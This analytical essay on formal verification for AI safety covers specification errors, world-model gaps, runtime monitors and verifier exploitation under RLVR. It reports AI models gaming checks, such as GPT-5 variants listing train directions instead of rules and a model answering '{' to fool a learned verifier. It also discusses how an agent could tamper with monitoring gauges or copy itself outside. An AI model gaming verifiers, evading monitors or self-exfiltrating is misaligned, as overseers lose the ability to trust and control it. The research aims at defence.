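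When the laptop receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a counter to zero. It increases the counter with every packet it encrypts, because the encryption is safe only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. The laptop then sends the fourth message to confirm that it has installed the key. If that message gets lost, the access point resends the third message, and the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero. It then reuses earlier counter values.

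On an ordinary network, a lost packet could occasionally cause this, probably without anyone noticing. An attacker can cause it deliberately by blocking the fourth message, then use the repeated values to decrypt traffic. The 2005 analysis covered the handshake's core components, but the attack depended on how resent messages, key installation and the encryption counter interact.

The repairs were also hard to get right. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to contain the attacks. Such models usually assume perfect encryption, but theirs let the attacker exploit repeated counter values. They found the attacks in the model when they left out the countermeasures, and they proved that certain countermeasures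 keep the keys secret.

By then, 15 years had passed since the proof sketches. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, so the early work understandably left things out. But the modellers knew which details to add because somebody had already carried out the attack. The builder of a containment system can't count on learning about omissions that way.

### Adversarial pressure on the theorem

Nate Soares raised this problem about Dalrymple's plan. Suppose the designers state a theorem whose proof would yield a policy that puts strawberries on a plate and then shuts down. Finding the policy takes a very capable AI, and Soares objected that such an AI would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the AI has aims of its own, it can look for a policy that meets every condition in the theorem and also serves those aims. He added that finding the strawberry policy is essentially the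 task of building and aligning an advanced AI, which the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

Dalrymple's reply is that the policy should fail in some member of the credal set, whatever trick the AI has in mind.

The reply works for the pump code even if the designers don't know which code starts the pump. They can add models in which any code may raise the inflow to 3 metres per hour for an unlimited time. A controller that sends any code then fails, while one that sends none still passes. The same approach can guard against undiscovered security holes in a computer if the model treats every unexamined action as possibly harmful.

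However, somebody had to realise that codes could affect the water. A credal set represents uncertainty about the effects of things in its models, and it may contain no member for an influence nobody thought of. For example, the controller might open and close the valve in a rhythm that shakes a pipe loose, or show an engineer a misleading display so that the engineer shuts the wrong gate.

Dalrymple may be right that an AI would find few exploitable holes in the science, because the known data leave most open questions in physics undecided, even for a very intelligent reasoner. But a world model can also leave out local facts, such as the pump code at one waterworks, which a technician might know and a modeller might not. The lean-zip and Wi-Fi failures didn't involve unknown science either.

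Soares also observed that much of the plan depends on sets that are wide enough to catch tricks and narrow enough to let useful policies through. If such sets exist, a small example should show them working. Dalrymple agreed that such an example should be possible to build. The tank is only a partial example, because its designers knew about the suspicious channel when they chose the set.

### What a wider set of models rejects

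In the tank example, considering a wider set of models is more cautious but leaves fewer provably safe controllers. The table shows how many remain as the set widens, among controllers like the earlier one, with an opening level and a lower closing level in whole centimetres.

| Inflow that the models allow, in metres per hour | Safe controllers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 115,440 |
| 0.8 to 2 | 97,020 |
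| 0.8 to 1.2, plus up to one hour a day at 3 | 57,970 |
| 0.8 to 3 | 0 |

Allowing for an hour-long flood each day rules out about half of the controllers, and allowing for a flood that never ends rules out all of them. The original controller, which opens the valve at 6 metres, only just passes the hour-long flood test. In the worst case, the flood starts right after a reading slightly below 6 metres. The water then rises by 1.5 metres before the valve opens and by another 0.5 metres before the flood ends, reaching almost 8 metres.

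So the designers can be quite cautious if they can justify a limit on how long the flood lasts. Rainfall records might justify a limit for storms, but not for an inflow that the agent controls, which is why the duration had to be unlimited in the models with the pump code.

Under those models, the verifier also rejects a controller that sends a code to alert an engineer when the water passes 7 metres. The alert would make the tank safer, but the verifier can't distinguish its code from one that starts the pump. To allow the alert, the designers have to trace what its code does and add the result to the model. They would have to do this for every useful action that the cautious model rules out.

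### Dickson's limitations and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world is too complicated for formal verification to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

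Biology would be much harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of all of them. Even with a proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe, a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

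Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Formal methods researchers use the term *sound overapproximation* for a model that allows everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. Such a model doesn't have to simulate every cell or include complete data about the starting conditions. The tank's model is a sound overapproximation as long as the real inflow stays between 0.8 and 1.2, even though it doesn't forecast the rain.

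This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation. A commenter on Dickson's essay similarly pointed out that the proposals involve narrower questions, such as whether a machine can synthesise certain known pathogens. But neither reply shows that anyone can find a true and useful bound for the threats Dickson lists. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The robot could beat most people, but as Ammann acknowledges, the approximation had no certified limit on its error. The rubber also wasn't trying to exploit that error, as an AI might.

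In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) had already complained that many papers in the field claim too much. Responding to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model lets people do anything after they read a text, the verifier will reject almost every plan that involves writing to people. An AI good at persuasion can exploit a model that assumes people will respond sensibly.

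Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly succeed or that it covers every AI risk. Part of the case is that AI will help people build better models of more complicated systems. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models. AI systems have since written formal proofs with millions of lines, which bears out the forecast about proofs, but there is much less evidence about models. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that the models AI systems learn for prediction usually leave out the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits that a safety argument needs. A learned model might predict that collisions are more common in fog without representing how a car's safety changes when its sensors degrade.

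### Searching for gaps before deployment

A builder can look for influences missing from the model by going through every output the agent can produce, including network messages, text on a screen and the timing of its actions, and identifying which variable in the model each one affects. If an output affects none of them, the builder can remove it, model its effects, or make worst-case assumptions about them in the model. For example, a waterworks that doesn't need maintenance codes can disconnect the controller from the network.

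The remaining assumptions need testing on the real system. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the verified code's surroundings rather than the code itself. It duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating system return errors. It also runs programs that the verification tools should reject. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the bugs it misses is the exhaustion of stack memory, which does not appear explicitly in the program's code.

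The builder can also reward an AI for finding errors in the model. In the tank example, an AI with access to the real waterworks, or a copy of it, would get credit for any permitted action that moves the water in a way the model rules out. The lean-zip experiment suggests that such a search can be quick and cheap. But finding nothing is weak evidence if the searcher is less capable than the agent the builder plans to deploy. If the searcher is that same agent, it may have reasons to hide its best discovery.

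### Monitoring the model while the agent acts

Some gaps will show up only in operation. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for systems such as cars and robots, turns a verified model into a test that runs alongside the real system. The test checks whether the model allows the change from each measurement to the next. ModelPlex derives the test from the model by proof, which avoids the mistakes a programmer could make when writing it by hand. As long as the measurements are accurate and pass the test, the safety proof applies to the real system's behavior. If they fail the test, a backup takes over.

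The tank monitor needs no information about the pump code. Suppose the controller starts the pump right after a reading just below 6 metres, with the valve closed. The next reading is almost 7.5 metres, a rise of 1.5 metres where the model allows at most 0.6, and the alarm goes off. If the valve opens at once, the backup has half an hour to shut down the pump before the water passes 8 metres.

A pump that raised the inflow above 4 metres per hour could make the tank overflow before that reading. A monitor that measured the level every minute would detect the departure from the model much sooner, because the model allows a rise of at most 2 centimetres a minute and even the weaker pump causes a rise of 5.

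Ammann describes a related design in which a complex, untrusted controller runs only while a simple one could still keep the system safe. In the tank, the untrusted controller might be allowed to keep the valve closed for the next half hour only if the level is at most 7.4 metres. At the greatest inflow in the model, the water then reaches 8 metres just as the simple controller opens the valve. The designers need a proof that covers only the next half hour, which is far easier than proving something about the next year. But they still depend on the model during that half hour, because an inflow of 3 metres per hour, which is more than the model allows, would raise the water to 8.9 metres.

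A guarantee holds only if the model is right, and runtime monitoring checks part of that condition. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but went too far in saying that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The complaint still has some merit, because once the designers rely on an alarm and a backup, safety also depends on how quickly the system notices a problem and whether the backup works, and the original proof covers neither.

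A monitor is also limited to checking what it measures. If the agent tampers with the gauge so that it shows the expected rises and falls, every reading will pass even if the tank overflows. A second gauge on a separate circuit would make this tampering harder. But water-level gauges would not show that the agent had pumped in sewage, and an agent that knows which variables the monitor tracks can look for plans that cause harm the monitor doesn't measure.

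Some harms are complete by the time anything unusual appears in the data. For example, an AI may already have copied itself to an outside computer, or a laboratory may already have shipped a dangerous DNA sample. Returning to a safe mode doesn't undo either one. The world model must therefore be right about such actions before the agent acts, or the agent must be unable to take them.

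## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose the proof checker has no bugs and the model of the water tank is exactly right. The waterworks logs the water level every six hours. An engineer copies the rule from the log and specifies that the level must be between 2 and 8 metres at every sixth hour. The specification does not limit the level in the hours between.

If the water starts at 5 metres, a controller can now close the valve for three hours and then open it for three. At the greatest inflow, the water rises to 8.6 metres and falls to 6.2 in time for the check, so the plan passes even though the water spends an hour and a quarter above 8 metres. A slightly more elaborate controller can do this indefinitely. At each check, it closes the valve for two hours if the level is above 6 metres, four hours if it is below 4, and three hours otherwise, then opens it until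 the next check. However the inflow varies, the level is between 2.8 and 7.2 metres at every check, but it can reach 9.6 metres in between.

An actor might prefer such a plan if the turbine's electricity sells for more at certain hours. Holding water back until then earns more, and the six-hour rule lets the actor hold back more than the tank should contain. A better proof checker or a better model would not help. A monitor that compares the tank with the model would not raise an alarm either, because the water never rises faster than the model allows.

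### Proofs of an easier theorem

Mathematics offers good evidence on how often formal statements differ from what people meant, because mathematicians have checked many of them against the original questions. In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

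Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But Erdős had asked it in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure 1997 collections. The proof did not appear to apply to the harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three others. Bloom speculated that Erdős had always meant the harder version and miswrote it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

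The Lean statement also had a translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The problem was easy because of the error in the source.

*Formal Conjectures* describes Google DeepMind's open collection of the same name, which holds 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 cases in which a statement did not match the intended meaning of its source.

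| Kind of error | Share of the 291 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation distorts the source | 48% | A missing condition made a conjecture disprovable |
| The translator misunderstands a Lean definition | 35% | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the endless zeros beyond a polynomial's last term |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 8% | A question about large enough numbers became one about all numbers |
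| The source misreports an earlier source | 5% | "At most" dropped out between two papers |
| Lean parses the formula in an unexpected way | 3% | A misplaced bracket |
| The original question is wrong | Under 1% | Erdős problem 728 lacked an upper limit, which made it trivial |

Misunderstandings of Lean's definitions are easy to reproduce with the tank. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Suppose a builder measures the level in whole centimetres and requires the square of (level − 500) to be at most 300². With ordinary integers, this keeps the level between 200 and 800. With Lean's natural numbers, every level below 500 gives a difference of 0, so an empty tank passes.

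An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven shifted the meaning slightly without making the problem easier, four were impossible to prove, and three weakened the claim. For a builder, the 3% rate of weakened claims is more relevant than the overall rate, because a weakened requirement lets bad plans through, while a requirement that no plan can meet is a nuisance.

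As with loopholes among plans, weakened statements make up a larger share of what a capable prover proves than of the whole collection, because they are easier to prove. If a prover solved 90% of the weakened 3% but only 1% of the other problems, about three-quarters of its successes would be proofs of the wrong theorem. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the whole collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find misstatements.

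The effect is weaker where the statements are simple. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which AI had translated into Lean. A DeepMind system had earlier resolved 44 of them, and human reviewers found none of those 44 misstated. Such conjectures generally involve only integers and elementary operations, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Adamczewski's own runs resolved 147, but nobody reviewed those statements further. Adamczewski thinks that some of the 492 are probably misstated and that those are easier to resolve.

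Informal proofs can also answer the wrong question. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites DeepMind's review of 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems, of which only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". Lean would reject the invalid arguments but accept a valid answer to a misread question, so a complete Lean proof closes only part of the gap that *LeanMarathon* says it closes.

### Auditing the Unique Games Conjecture

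Some of the most impressive AI proofs have statements that people can check without understanding the proof. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which many clocks must each be set to a whole hour, subject to rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". In some puzzles, almost all the rules can hold at once, while in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard if the clock faces have enough hours. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

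OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026, along with a Lean version. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

An auditor can check the statement without understanding that construction, but has to read the definitions of a puzzle, of the share of rules that can hold at once, and of NP-hardness. The definition of NP-hardness needs the most care. A proof that telling the puzzles apart is NP-hard gives an efficient procedure for turning any instance of another hard problem into a puzzle with the same answer. If the definition left out "efficient", the procedure could solve the other problem, however long that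 took, and then output one of two ready-made puzzles. The formal statement would then be easy to prove, but it would not show that telling the puzzles apart is hard.

Under the faulty definition, deciding whether a number is even would be NP-hard. An auditor can test for this mistake by trying to prove that absurd result from the definition. If the proof succeeds, the definition is wrong.

The length of a specification matters too. *2-Coloring Cycles in One Round*, a Lean project on distributed computing, has more than 17,000 lines of code, but a reader needs to read fewer than 200 to know exactly what it proves. Those lines build on definitions in Lean's mathematical library that many other proofs have already used. If the library's definition of a prime number wrongly included 1, for example, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes would fail,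 and someone would have noticed. A new definition of "safe drinking water" would not have been tested in this way. The library also lacks some mathematical definitions. Buzzard pointed out in 2025 that it could not yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, because it lacked both of the quantities that the conjecture says are equal.

It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement, preferably before a proof exists. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when a counterexample appeared in July 2026, so a formal proof could confirm the counterexample against a statement nobody had tailored to it. OpenAI used the collection's version of the Navier–Stokes problem, changing only technical details such as notation. For Erdős problem 367, Boris Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against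 AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

Solving a problem as officially stated may not answer everything people want to know, even when the statement is careful. The Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI established two of them by showing that a fluid under an external force can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down. That result doesn't settle what happens without such a force.

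Expert readers still have to choose between interpretations. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Bloom reviewed every statement that AI had translated for it. Where a problem was ambiguous, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. The paper also describes an earlier AI result on problem 741, which depended on the meaning of "density". The AI disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. All three meanings are precise, but it is unclear from the original question which one Erdős meant.

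### When AI writes the specification

The risk is greater if the AI that writes the proof also writes the statement. In *From 67% to 97%*, a user posting as igorrivin (2026) ran Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. It produced a checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements meant what the book asked. At least 30% of the problems therefore ended with a checked proof of the wrong statement.

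AI-written specifications for software can fail in the same ways. A trivial specification accepts every program, and an incomplete one accepts some wrong programs, as the first sorting specification accepted a program that always returns the empty list. Researchers used to grade AI-written specifications against expert-written ones, but this was unreliable and limited them to a few hundred simple problems. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) summarises an alternative, VeriEquivBench, which has 2,389 programming problems and grades answers with an *equivalence score*. The score is based on checking whether the program meets the specification and whether the specification allows no output except the program's.

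This catches trivial and incomplete specifications without an expert's answer to compare against. But it can't catch a mistake that the program and the specification share. If a user wants numbers in ascending order, and an AI writes both a program and a specification for descending order, the two are equivalent. The score also suits problems with a single right answer better than it suits the tank problem, which thousands of controllers would solve.

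The same newsletter covers a benchmark in which models received a finished specification and had to write a program and prove it correct. Adding a plain-English description of the task made no notable difference to their success. The models may work from the formal text and make little use of the purpose behind it, or the specifications may already have contained everything useful.

Often no specification exists for the AI to recover. The newsletter discusses *Specifications don't exist*, an essay from the verification company Galois, as an example of the "elicitation and validation problem", which is the problem of finding out what people want and then checking that the formal version captures it. The waterworks staff may never have decided whether 8.1 metres for ten minutes is acceptable, in which case an AI that writes "at most 8 metres at all times" decides for them.

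*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write specifications for judging other AI agents. The model breaks a user's instruction into simple facts to look up in the record of what the agent did. Ordinary code reads some of these facts from structured data, and the model extracts the rest. The model then writes formulas that the facts must satisfy, and a solver checks whether they do. The aim is to leave only small judgements to the model and all the logic to the solver.

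Their example is a trip to Paris with two rules: the budget is $800, and if the traveller flies, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the solver rejects the trip because of the dates. The verdict is right, but even with only two rules, the formula is weaker than the instruction. It requires check-in on or after the day of arrival, so a hotel that starts on 20 March would also pass, leaving the traveller without a room for four nights.

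Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language models that judge agents directly. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model, accuracy ranged from 64% to 97%, depending on the benchmark and the agent. But these figures measure agreement with the majority vote of three language models, one of which was also Claude Opus 4.5. They show that splitting a judgement into small parts helps a model agree with the panel, but they don't measure how often the panel was right about what users wanted.

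Most of the remaining errors came from the language model's steps, either breaking up the instruction or extracting facts. Zhou and colleagues describe the design as immune to persuasion because the solver ignores the agent's explanations. That is true of the solver, but the design still relies on a trained evaluator, the language model, in a smaller role. An agent that misleads the model about a fact, or benefits from a lax formula, gets a favourable verdict even if the solver makes no mistakes.

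They also gave agents the specification and a list of violations, and let them revise their actions. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. Such precise feedback helps an agent that aims to comply, but if an agent aims only to pass the check, the feedback would also show it exactly which formula to get around.

### Tests for a specification

One test is to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. If the tank is safe, the level three hours after a check should be at most 8 metres. Under the six-hour rule, this proof fails because there is a case in which the level reaches 8.6 metres. *Formal Conjectures* relies heavily on such tests, and more than a third of its entries are simple supporting statements that establish how its definitions behave. A builder should also prove that at least one plan passes and at least one fails. But this method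 covers only the consequences that someone thinks to test. A specification might imply every expected fact about the water level and still permit untreated sewage.

A specification can be tested on known cases without any proofs. The waterworks could collect records of ordinary days and past overflows, then check that the specification accepts the ordinary days and rejects the overflows. A past overflow that began and ended between two checks would pass the six-hour rule, which would reveal the mistake. Invented cases can extend the collection to accidents that haven't happened yet. Still, the cases cover only what people have experienced or imagined, and an actor searching for loopholes will look beyond them. And if the builder keeps adjusting the specification until it gets every case right, those cases are no longer good evidence that it works on new ones.

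Two teams can also formalise the same requirement separately and use a prover to check whether their versions are equivalent. If one team writes "at all times" and the other "at every sixth hour", the prover can show that the first implies the second but not the reverse. The 8.6-metre case again exposes the difference, and the teams then have to ask the waterworks which version it meant. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams worked from the same faulty document. Two faithful translations of Erdős's 1997 wording would have agreed and still missed the harder problem. Two copies of one language model may also share a misreading, so the teams should differ in their sources as well as their members.

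The most demanding test is to reward an AI for finding plans that pass the verifier but that people reject. Someone has to review what it finds, starting with any success that looks suspiciously easy. The proof for Erdős problem 124 was very short, a sign that the question was easier than one would expect of a problem that had been open for thirty years. For the tank, a search for the highest water level that any passing controller can reach would immediately find the six-hour loophole.

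Unlike the other tests, this search can find loopholes that nobody imagined. But it has the same limits as an AI search for gaps in the model, and it also relies on people to recognise a bad plan. If the plan describes the sewage connection as "auxiliary inflow 4", a reviewer may approve it.

None of these tests shows what was meant. Bloom could tell that Aristotle had solved the easier version because he knew where else Erdős had asked the question, which was not in the Lean file.

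### Safety properties and the meaning of "harm"

Dalrymple responds to these difficulties by specifying a conservative safety property instead of everything people value. This is easier because a safety specification must exclude harmful plans but may also exclude harmless ones, so it doesn't have to define harm. For example, "between 2 and 8 metres at all times" rejects a plan that lets the water reach 8.1 metres for a minute, which would probably hurt nobody.

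The builder can handle the sewage the same way, by requiring that all water entering the tank come from the river through the treatment plant. The builder then doesn't have to define safe drinking water or list every possible contaminant. The rule would reject clean water from a neighbouring town in an emergency, but it blocks contaminants that nobody thought to list, and the staff can easily understand it.

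The usual objection is that terms such as "harm" are hard to define, and it becomes stronger as an agent's work becomes more varied. A definition of harm has to distinguish a surgeon's cut from an attacker's, for example. Dalrymple hoped to build on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising *boundaries*, such as the skin or a cell membrane, that separate a living thing from its surroundings. A rule against crossing a person's boundary would prevent many serious injuries, but it would also prevent surgery unless it included an exception for consent. Consent obtained by deception shouldn't count, so the specification would also have to define deception. Unlike "density", for which mathematicians had three precise meanings to choose from, "deception" has no precise meaning that courts, doctors and advertisers would all accept.

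A trained network could decide what counts as harm or deception, but then an actor can exploit the network. More rules can close particular gaps, but each rule is another chance to make a mistake. If 3% of formal statements are weaker than intended, as in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*, and the errors are independent, a fifty-rule specification has about a 78% chance of containing at least one weak rule. The rate for safety rules may be quite different, and other rules may block the plans that a weak one lets through. Someone also has to review all fifty rules, and one reader of Dalrymple's plan objected that people judge formal statements poorly even when the statements are only a few hundred lines long.

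The claim that safety is easier to specify is therefore convincing for a system that can do damage in only a few physical ways. The tank needs a handful of rules about levels, valves and water sources, and people with no knowledge of formal proofs can debate each one. The claim is much less convincing for an agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients, because rules that exclude every harmful conversation without defining harm would probably exclude most useful ones too.

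## Deciding how the agent uses the verdict

A builder can use a verifier in three ways. As a *filter*, it discards failing plans that the AI made for some reason other than passing the verifier. As a *reward*, it supplies the score that training uses to adjust the AI. As a *goal*, it gives the approval that the finished AI tries to get. The same verifier can be used in more than one of these ways, and training on a reward can produce an AI whose goal is the reward.

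### A filter, a reward and a goal

Turner's argument is about the AI's goal. Suppose someone tells an AI that the six-hour rule for the water tank is a mistake, because the tank can overflow between checks. If the AI's only aim is a pass, it can use this information only as a tip for getting one. With a pass-or-fail verdict, though, it gains nothing from a loophole as long as an honest plan also passes and is easy to find. If the honest plan is hard to find or doesn't exist, the AI has a strong reason to look for a loophole and can use all its abilities to do so.

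Turner explicitly set training aside. A reward can reinforce a loophole even if the AI doesn't want a pass or know that a verifier exists. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of every kind of accepted answer by the same factor. On an easy task, 10% of the AI's first attempts are honest successes and 0.1% use a loophole, so loopholes make up 1% of accepted answers and stay at 1%. On a hard task, 0.1% of first attempts still use a loophole but only 0.01% are honest successes, so loopholes make up 91% of accepted answers and training mostly teaches the loophole. Real models also carry habits between tasks, so a trick that works on many tasks gets reinforcement from all of them.

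Researchers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the training raises the average reward while making answers less correct. It proposes auditing some answers and using the results to correct the training. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced exploitation and increased correctness.

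A filter gives the AI the least reason to search for loopholes. If the AI plans the pumping to keep the town supplied and never learns the verdict, it will use the six-hour loophole only by accident. But this depends on the AI's goal. If it picks whichever passing plan earns the most from electricity, it will find the loophole without caring about the verdict, because the most profitable plan holds back too much water between checks. Turner argued similarly that an alarm that vetoes suspicious plans by giving them the lowest possible score just creates a new scoring function, which has to be right about every plan the AI might consider.

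Retries also weaken the distinction. An AI that receives the reason for each rejection and revises its plan until the plan passes is trying to get the verifier's approval, at least during that task.

### Rules about trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested language models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one as going east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train. The program makes no mistakes, but a model can pass by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west").

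The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and cars, without changing their colours or other features, and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The table shows results for the harder half of the 1,000 puzzles.

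| Model | Shortcuts on 250 medium puzzles | Shortcuts on 250 hard puzzles | Hard puzzles solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini found more correct rules but also took more shortcuts. Some shortcuts were disguised as rules. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several named cars, each of which belonged to a particular eastbound train.

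Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the models trained without it took none. The comparison is imperfect, because OLMo-3 32B was also trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts, and outsiders can only presume how OpenAI trained its models. However, OLMo-3.1 32B had more RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B and did take some shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a smaller OLMo model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. The first copy scored the same on both checks until about step 250, but by the end it scored about 3.5 points higher on the original check, out of a maximum of 10. The second copy's scores on the two checks stayed nearly equal. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only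 in the check, so the first copy very probably learned the shortcut because of the loophole in its reward.

The stricter check has a loophole too. A model could list the eastbound trains by their features instead of their names. If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, the list passes both checks, so the gap doesn't reveal the exploit.

### Answers and proofs that a language model grades

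In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared exact, rule-based verifiers with learned ones on mathematics problems with known answers. The rule-based verifiers used handwritten rules to decide whether an answer matched the known one. When they accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For instance, they might fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes.

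The researchers therefore had a small language model reconsider the answers that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this combination reached an average test score of 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. It became more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but after about 450 rounds of training Qwen against it, Qwen's reward rose sharply while the share of its answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. Qwen had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted. This did not happen when Qwen was trained with the rules alone.

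Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of trick answer on a range of learned verifiers. Before fine-tuning, the small verifier accepted empty symbols such as "{" about 24% of the time. Qwen never exploited this in training, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough, which fits Shah's view that an evaluator needs to be robust only against the actor it faces. Another learned verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of trick answer, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgements throughout a training run. A learned evaluator can therefore resist exploitation, at least by a model of this size.

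Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to grade than short answers. *MaxProof* describes how the AI company MiniMax trained its models to write such proofs, using other language models as graders. For the M2 series, a single model graded each proof against a rubric. Scores rose, but the share of proofs that got a high score in training and a low one from an independent grader also rose, from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs nearly tripled in length, and the share that began with "We are given" went from about 10% to 90%. At difficult steps, the model sometimes wrote "it can be shown" without giving the argument.

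For the next model, M3, MiniMax gave zero to answers with known faults and rewrote the rest in a uniform style before grading. Three differently configured graders then scored each proof, and only the lowest score counted. MiniMax chose to reject more good proofs to accept fewer bad ones, which is also the priority in a sound checker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that M3, using a search over many candidate proofs, scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on those of the 2026 US olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal. An imperfect evaluator can evidently train a strong prover if its builders do enough to limit exploitation.

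Even strong models accept many invalid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%.

These studies show that models exploit exact evaluators differently from learned ones, but not that they always do so less often. Nonsense and style led the learned evaluators to accept bad answers. The exact ones accepted answers that met the written requirement, even when it didn't capture the task's purpose. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the exact check was also harder to exploit, because it compared each answer with the correct one and rarely let a wrong answer pass. In the train puzzles, many answers could meet the requirement without serving the task's purpose, and the model learned to produce them.

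### Program tests and formal proofs

None of these experiments rewarded a model for formal proofs. The exact evaluators were ordinary programs that checked particular cases. Hard-coded answers can pass such checks, as they did for the AI-written C compiler, but they don't help with a formal proof that covers every input.

However, requiring a formal proof would not have prevented the shortcut in the train puzzles. The list gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, and a model could prove that formally. To exclude the list, the specification would have to require the rule to still work after renaming.

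Exact tests can also have bugs, such as accepting a program because of what it prints without checking that it works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends using fuzzing to find these bugs before training begins. The closest evidence on using formal proofs as a reward is DeepSeek-Prover-V2's exploit, which worked because of the code around Lean's kernel.

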